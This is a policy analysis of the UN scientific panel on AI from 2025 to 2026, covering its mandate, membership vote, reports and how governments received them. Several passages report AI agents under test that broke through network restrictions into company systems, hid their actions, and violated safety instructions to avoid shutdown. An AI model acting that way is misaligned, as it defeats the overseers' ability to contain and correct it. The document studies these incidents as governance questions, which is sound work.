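Published accounts disagree about which draft first limited the panel's mandate to non-military AI. Global Partners Digital found the limit in the second revision, while Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) lists it as an addition in the third.

| Text | What the non-military limit covers |
|---|---|
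| Elements paper and zero draft | There is no limit |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Global Digital Compact, whose actions are "in the non-military domain" |
| Third revision, 24 June | The new resolution, which "focuses on" non-military AI |
| Fourth revision, 17 July, and resolution 79/325 | The resolution and the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, which are "limited to" non-military AI |

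CADE's summary of the first revision does not mention a limit. The phrase was in the UN text by 4 June, but only to describe an earlier agreement. The drafters applied it to the resolution itself in the UN text of 24 June and to the panel's work in that of 17 July. By then it was agreed language, since both of the Assembly's 2024 resolutions on AI had a similar limit.

Global Partners Digital feared that the panel would have to ignore "dual-use" systems, which have both civil and military uses. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", which suggests that the exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is used, not on the system itself. If so, the panel can examine whether a general-purpose model helps criminals attack a hospital's computers, but not how an army uses the same model. It could also study how a company might lose control of an AI agent, but probably not how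 an armed force might. Members who want to avoid a dispute with governments may leave out topics that the resolution allows.

### No duty to record dissent

The resolution does not require the panel to record dissent, whereas the rules of the International AI Safety Report and the IPCC require authors to describe disagreement among experts. The resolution also does not specify how the 40 members should decide on a text, such as by consensus or by vote. A member who wanted to publish a minority view could cite the resolution's principles of "scientific credibility and rigour" and "inclusive participation", but the majority could refuse without breaking any rule.

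There is a reasonable argument for leaving rules on how to present disagreement out of the mandate. Scientists who are supposed to be independent should probably choose their own methods, and governments that set such rules might have gone on to prescribe which views counted as credible. But keeping governments out removes only one pressure to understate disagreement. It does not remove the experts' own wish to present a united view, which also affected the ozone assessments.

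Governments cannot approve or amend the panel's reports. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views", which panel members are free to ignore. As with the International AI Safety Report, this arrangement protects the authors but does not commit governments to the findings.

Governments do have indirect influence over the panel. The Assembly can decide at its 2027–28 session, before the first members' terms end, whether to continue the panel's mandate. The UN must support the panel from existing resources, supplemented by voluntary donations that governments, companies and other donors must disclose. Panel members who want it to survive therefore have a reason to avoid offending governments, even though no official can edit their work.

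### The appeal for red lines

Four weeks after the Assembly adopted the resolution, experts made a much more direct demand of governments. On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the Assembly's annual debate, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Its more than 200 prominent signatories, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, urged governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with robust means of enforcing them. They wrote that some advanced systems had already behaved deceptively and that many experts expected meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult.

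The signatories did not settle where the lines should be, though the organisers suggested examples, such as banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission and keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Like the pause letter of 2023, the appeal listed a wide range of dangers, from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, so people with very different fears could sign it. Governments would still have had to choose the limits, and the Seoul ministers had already failed to set thresholds.

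Two days later the Security Council debated AI and heard from Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford. Choi was more concerned that only a few countries and companies could build advanced AI. Michael Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI, and he said much the same at the New Delhi summit the following February.

At the Global Dialogue, which opened on 25 September, the G77 called for finance, technology transfer and "practical, actionable and implementable outcomes" for developing countries. It did not mention red lines. The G77 had been asking for such help since the negotiations began, so its statement shows its main priorities but does not reveal what it thought of the red lines appeal.

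The UN's new arrangements were also poorly suited to the request. The panel could not recommend a ban, since its reports had to be non-prescriptive. Red lines for military AI, including nuclear weapons, were outside the remit of both the panel and the Dialogue. The consultations on "common understandings" were part of the second Dialogue, in 2027, after the appeal's deadline. Governments could have negotiated elsewhere, but the nine that signed the Paris Call, weeks before the deadline, did not agree on a threshold either. The deadline may have been unrealistic. Governments took two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, even though they were discussing a single group of chemicals.

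### The vote on the 40 members

More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres recommended a list, and the Assembly voted on it on 12 February 2026 because the United States had requested a recorded vote. The list was approved by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (UN, 2026). The other 72 members did not vote. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

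The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on core missions such as peace and security instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would determine economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, and governments had barred it from military AI, the part of AI closest to peace and security. In the UN's account of the speech, she did not criticise any of the 40 experts or discuss how dangerous AI is.

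Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could register its objection in the vote only by abstaining or voting against all 40 members. Voting this way makes it equally hard for governments to remove an expert whose opinions they dislike and one who has a conflict of interest.

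The drafters had tightened the rules on such conflicts in June by changing "encourages" to "requires" in the sentence on candidates disclosing their interests. But the resolution does not specify who should judge the disclosures or when a member should step aside. At a later meeting with the co-chairs, the EU asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, since many members had ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes (EEAS's *EU Statement*).

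Most of the other speakers in February repeated their positions from the negotiations. The G77 welcomed the list and regretted the vote, and China wanted the panel to treat capacity building as a "core issue". Only the British representative asked how the panel would deal with disagreement. He urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and "manage differences of opinion", and to publish those rules, though the resolution did not oblige them to do either.

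## The UN panel's first findings and what governments did with them, 2026

The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the General Assembly appointed its 40 members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, the journalist who had announced the appeal for red lines. The members wrote the report in about six weeks. They warned that the risk of losing control of AI agents was growing, but did not mention that experts disagree about how likely such a loss of control is.

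### How the panel reported agreement and doubt

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) described its task as documenting "international scientific consensus and disagreements". Its preliminary report has no confidence scale and no section for dissenting views. A disclaimer states that the text represents a "broad consensus" and that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Readers therefore can't tell which points some members rejected.

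The panel described disagreement best in its chapter on economics. It reported forecasts ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to a scenario of full automation, in which output grows roughly tenfold and wages fall sharply. It also gave the median estimate from a survey of economists, AI researchers and skilled forecasters, and explained that they disagreed mainly about how labour markets would absorb AI, not about whether AI would advance.

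In one passage on loss of control, the panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight is "unable to adequately manage this". It cited no source for either statement. It said that "some forecasters" expect AI to speed up its own development, but stated as its own view that this would make loss of control more likely. Elsewhere it listed keeping AI agents controllable among the "unsolved problems".

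The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, which the UN panel relied on repeatedly and listed twice in its references, said that expert opinion on loss of control "varies greatly". The panel left this out, although Bengio had led the work on both texts.

In its final chapter, the panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. They include AI's effects on jobs and the environment, and the use of AI by non-state groups to make chemical or biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list. The panel called the seven areas examples, so the omission may mean little. But a reader could easily conclude from it that the science of biological misuse is less settled than that of loss of control.

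The panel included the range of economic forecasts, and it could have added one sentence saying that experts disagree about loss of control. In its defence, it had only six weeks to assess a whole field, and its claims about loss of control were arguably modest. Someone can accept that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems and still think a catastrophe very unlikely.

The panel also came close to making recommendations, although governments had required its reports to be "non-prescriptive". It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and that society should ensure it does not build and deploy systems "with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, the second statement sets a stricter standard than any government had accepted at Bletchley or Seoul.

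### How the warning changed on its way to the public

The table follows the panel's finding about control from the body of the report to the statements at its launch.

| Where | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter on governance | Reliable methods for keeping control "remain underdeveloped" | |
| Executive summary | Such methods "are lacking" | Slight amplification |
| Bengio, press release | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause "catastrophic harm" | Severe harm added; loss of control combined with misuse |
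| Ressa, press release | Risks to societies, security and "our species" are "too high" | Amplification; a finding becomes a judgement |
| Ressa, press conference | "Control is not guaranteed" | Close to the report, but without the detail |
| Guterres, press conference | "We can no longer say we did not know" | The finding itself lost |

The difference between "underdeveloped" and "lacking" is small, because an underdeveloped method is hardly reliable. A change in the panel's main message matters more. In its chapter on AI science, the panel wrote that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace" with AI. On the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*, the "central warning" is that current safeguards "cannot keep pace". "Cannot" sounds like a limit rather than a shortfall that money and staff might correct, though the wording is defensible because it refers only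 to current safeguards, and better ones might keep up. IISD, which reports on UN meetings, opened its account of the launch with this stronger version.

The executive summary specifies that AI systems had violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down "in laboratory settings", an important qualification that a passage on deception in the body of the report does not make clear. Ressa included the qualification when she spoke to reporters, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

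In the press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), Bengio says that science "cannot guarantee" safety. This is accurate, but it would be true whether the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% or 50%, so all five invented experts in the first section could agree with it. The statement does have implications for who should have to prove safety, because regulators of aircraft and medicines expect manufacturers to provide the evidence. If governments applied the same rule to AI, the missing guarantee would be a reason to withhold approval. The panel did not argue for such a rule, and its mandate probably would not have allowed it to.

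Ressa's press statement has less support in the report. Whether a risk is "too high" depends on how much risk people will accept, and the panel did not examine risks to the human species as such.

At the press conference, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She said 40 scientists who have to agree "build toward the center" instead of adopting the most alarming claim, and that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". The disclaimer contradicts this last claim because it lets members reject parts of the text. Her argument about the centre is also incomplete, because a member who thought loss of control implausible would have had to compromise too. Bargaining could have made the report more alarming than some members wanted and less alarming than others did.

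Bengio spoke more openly about uncertainty to reporters than the panel had in its report. He said that some researchers expected AI progress to level off, and that he knew of no evidence for this but progress could still level off within a month. He described AI that designs ever better AI as "just one plausible scenario" and said he was "agnostic" about forecasts that it was 18 months or two years away. The report's section on possible futures gives only one sequence, which ends with self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration".

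An AFP journalist asked whether a panel that makes no recommendations would repeat the failure of the early IPCC, whose reports described climate change without getting governments to act. Bengio answered that people distort the truth when they mix it with preferences, citing the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that process had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. But the disagreement about control was still lost from the panel's preliminary report, which nobody outside the panel had edited.

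Secretary-General António Guterres spoke before the co-chairs. According to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), he drew "a single lesson", that governments and the public will lose influence over the outcome if AI keeps advancing before they agree on common rules. He ended by saying that "the science is here" and that "we can no longer say we did not know", but he did not specify what was now known. His statement is fair for unequal access to computing power, which the panel had documented with figures, but it fits loss of control only if what governments now know is that nobody can promise them safety. Ressa repeated the statement several times and called the report the moment when the world "stops being able to say it didn't know". Minutes later, she told reporters that the report was honest about what the panel did not know.

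### What governments took from Geneva

Governments discussed the report at the first full session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel had called its report preliminary and promised a comprehensive one in 2027, but *CUTS Daily Bulletin # 01* (2026), from the research organisation CUTS International, introduced the July report as "the first comprehensive, evidence-based global assessment".

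Loss of control had already become less prominent by then. On 1 July, Ressa had given reporters three headlines: the pace of AI was not slowing, power was concentrating, and control was not guaranteed. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reported that Guterres named three main findings in Geneva: the speed of development, the concentration of power, and the persuasiveness of AI-generated falsehoods and deception. His list had disinformation in place of control. The panel had also covered disinformation at length, and Ressa had studied it for years.

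Most governments wanted to discuss access to AI technology. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), which compares their written statements, identifies universal access as the recurring theme that could produce commitments. It found that the statements contained very little on where governments could address risks to peace or security. The G77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on them. Organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the months before the meeting. IT-Online (2026) reported that governments were the only group to put capacity building first, and that most other groups put safety first.

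The meeting's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September. They identified four areas of emerging convergence, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table compares these with the eight main findings in the panel's report.

| Panel's finding | In the four areas of convergence? |
|---|---|
| AI is advancing faster than people can measure or govern it | No |
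| Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models | Only as unequal access to computing power |
| AI's inputs and benefits are uneven across countries and languages | Yes |
| The AI divide concerns capacity to shape AI, not just access | Yes, in very similar words |
| AI needs skills, institutions and infrastructure to be useful | Yes |
| AI agents require a major change in governance, partly because of loss of control | No |
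| AI can erode a shared sense of reality | No |
| AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights | Yes |

The findings that reached the list mostly support requests for investment, training and technology. The omitted findings would have required governments to consider restraining companies or, for disinformation, perhaps their own conduct. The only general reference to danger is a clause about weighing AI's opportunities "against its risks".

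Disagreement among governments does not fully explain the omission of loss of control. The co-chairs listed human rights although several delegations had not mentioned them, perhaps because it was easy to agree on protecting children. They therefore had some freedom to include a subject that mattered to only some participants. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* records a session of nearly three hours on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which the co-chairs could also have drawn on. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, had himself called for "safety by design and meaningful human oversight". But the co-chairs were listing points on which views had converged, and delegates may have discussed loss of control without agreeing on anything.

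Civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include red lines in their summary, but none of the groups' red lines appears among the four areas of convergence. The list in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* includes bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, the use of AI for lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. It does not include a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, which was one of the examples suggested by the organisers of the appeal Ressa announced in 2025.

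### The September brief

In July the panel was planning to write its first short briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of regulation. It changed its plans after AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing for cybersecurity got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The panel published a brief about the incident on 21 September, as world leaders gathered for the General Assembly.

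The panel settled whether its mandate let it publish briefs separately from its annual report. In July it wrote that the resolution allows them "in addition to" that report, and no government appears to have stopped it from acting on this reading. The panel could therefore issue something very like the "early warnings" that negotiators had removed from its tasks in 2025.

The brief is more careful than the July report about what the panel does not know. The web page that introduces it, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, describes the incident as a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intended. The panel gave no probability or date. Its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that the brief neither predicts severe loss of control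 nor treats this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This matters because governments often treat the absence of a forecast as reassurance.

The panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. This was better evidence than company reports alone, but it still depended on the companies for access. One incident also can't show how often AI agents behave this way. The panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern.

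The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. The International AI Safety Report's February definition was much stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The incident involving OpenAI's agents does not meet the stricter definition, because people stopped it. Under the panel's definition, OpenAI had arguably lost control of its agents for a while. Officials who accept the same account of the incident could therefore disagree about whether loss of control has already happened.

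Bengio and Yann LeCun had explained such escapes differently, and the panel accepted part of each explanation. The press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity "the default interpretation and immediate lesson", which is close to LeCun's complaint about badly built test environments. It then describes a "more insidious and grave concern" that agents may develop their own goals in today's training, "knowingly violate safety instructions" and hide what they have done. LeCun would presumably object to "knowingly". Evidence that agents hid their actions does not establish what, if anything, they knew.

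In the same release, Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents broke into real systems, but they were being trained or tested at the time, and OpenAI was testing their ability to hack. The incident is stronger evidence than a simulated one, but an escape by a model doing ordinary work for a customer would be stronger still.

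### What was unravelling

The press release also states that "in simple terms, the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". Journalists liked the word "unravelling", but the panel's web page on the brief uses nothing as strong.

| Source, 21 September | What was "unravelling" |
|---|---|
| Panel's press release | "The traditional model of safeguarding" |
| Xinhua | "Traditional safeguards for AI agents" |
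| UN News | "Current firewalls" |
| The News International | "AI safety" |

The headline of *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is close to the panel's wording. The article kept the panel's careful statement that AI safety "may be becoming" a matter of collective security, but left out that the panel had not predicted severe loss of control. The UN's own news service, in an article republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), narrowed the claim by referring to "firewalls", which usually means filters on a computer network. The News International's *UN experts say AI safety is ‘unravelling’* (2026) broadened it the most. "AI safety" covers everything from content filters to the study of how models reason, and the panel had not found that all of it was failing. The panel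 was partly responsible for these versions, because it supplied the metaphor and offered it as the simple explanation.

### Speeches during the Assembly's high-level week

Leaders and ministers mentioned AI in 128 of their 194 statements in the Assembly's debate that month, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The UN reported that questions of "control, accountability and equitable access" were prominent. "Control" here could refer to whether people can stop an AI system or to which companies and countries own it. A president who asks for control over AI may be worried about dependence on American models, as most of the G7 had been in June.

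Guterres described AI risk in more alarming terms than the panel did. Days before the session opened, he named "runaway AI" as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and deepening inequality. The panel had called loss of control a possible route to harm and declined to estimate its likelihood. Guterres is not bound by the panel's wording, and he was plainly using "existential" loosely, since he also applied it to inequality. But a listener would reasonably have assumed that the UN's scientists had reached the same conclusion.

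On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. France chaired the meeting and based its case for the Council's involvement mainly on misuse, arguing that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Misuse is a more familiar subject for the Council than machines with their own goals. On the same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

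In 2023 the American and British representatives had not mentioned loss of control to the Council. Now it was on the agenda, and Bengio could cite real incidents. But the American position on what to do had not softened. Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Center on International Cooperation described China's position as the opposite of the American one, but also reported a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents. They could apparently cooperate on responding to an escaped AI agent without agreeing on who should govern AI or how likely a catastrophe is.

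### Misaligned agents or careless companies

Some critics thought the panel's explanation of the incident suited the companies. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that the panel treated the breach mainly as a failure to align a model rather than a failure of oversight by OpenAI. They argued that the panel had presented corporate misconduct as a "technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and sidelined the well-tested remedy of holding companies liable. They also questioned why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief and treated it as a problem with AI agents in particular.

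The panel can answer part of this. In its press release, it blamed neglected cybersecurity, and one member, Qinghua Lu, said that safeguards had to cover "both the AI itself and the system around it". In July the panel had written that liability rules needed to account for AI agents. The two explanations are compatible, since a company that trains an agent to pursue the wrong goal is responsible for the training as well as for the weak security around the test. Still, the panel ranked the technical concern as more serious, and that ranking encourages governments to fund alignment research before they enforce the law. The brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, but the panel cannot compel a company to hand over evidence, as investigators in those industries usually can.

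The writer Eryk Salvaggio has made a related objection, that the panel's definition of AI hides human responsibility. The preliminary report defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", without mentioning the people who choose the data, the goals and when to release a system. But elsewhere in the report the panel wrote that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". At the launch, Bengio said that AI was "not some God-given thing" and that people develop it "under societal rules and incentives". Salvaggio's objection therefore applies better to the definition than to the report as a whole. The definition may still matter more, because drafters can copy it into the next resolution as agreed language without the qualifications.

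Tucker and colleagues also complained that the panel was opaque. In February, the British government had asked the members to publish rules on how they would handle disagreement. The July report describes a "broad consensus" without explaining how the members reached it or naming anyone who objected. Outsiders can't tell whether the members readily agreed on the confident passages about loss of control or disputed them first. This would be a weakness in any assessment, but it is more serious here because Bengio has argued publicly for years that the risk is real. None of this shows that he imposed his view on the other 39 members.

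### Human control as a principle

By November, loss of control had appeared in official texts again, though mainly in ones that a single government or a small group controlled. France included it in the chair's statement after the G7 ministers' meeting in October, and nine governments signed the Paris Call, which names it. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might be near a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction.

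Burnham said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI, covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British law, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. Supporters of a law might see this as a way to postpone it, since Burnham can't control how long the G20's members take to agree.

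His warning about self-improvement is close to the scenario Bengio had described in July, and it kept some of the uncertainty, since Burnham said only that the tipping point could be near. The call for human control, by contrast, expresses a principle, which a government can endorse without accepting that people might lose control. LeCun, who thinks they will not, could sign it too. This makes the wording a good candidate for agreement in the G20, whose members include the United States, China, Russia, India and Saudi Arabia, but a signature would be little evidence of what any of them believed.

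The evidence behind this return comes from fewer sources than the number of statements suggests. The panel's brief, Bengio's speech to the Security Council and the Paris Call's promise to share information about "AI control incidents" all followed the escapes of 2026, which outsiders know about mostly from the companies involved and from METR's investigation. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and his non-profit, LawZero, signed the Paris Call. Governments that cite the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report and the speech to the Council are therefore relying partly on Bengio each time. The evidence for the incidents does not depend on him, and LeCun does not dispute that they happened.

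The second Global Dialogue among all UN members will take place in New York in May 2027. The panel plans to publish its first comprehensive report in time for it, and the co-chairs are supposed to work towards "common understandings" on AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) suggests that the co-chairs use the panel's work as a "trusted scientific compass". The Geneva co-chairs had the panel's July report but left loss of control off their list of shared concerns.
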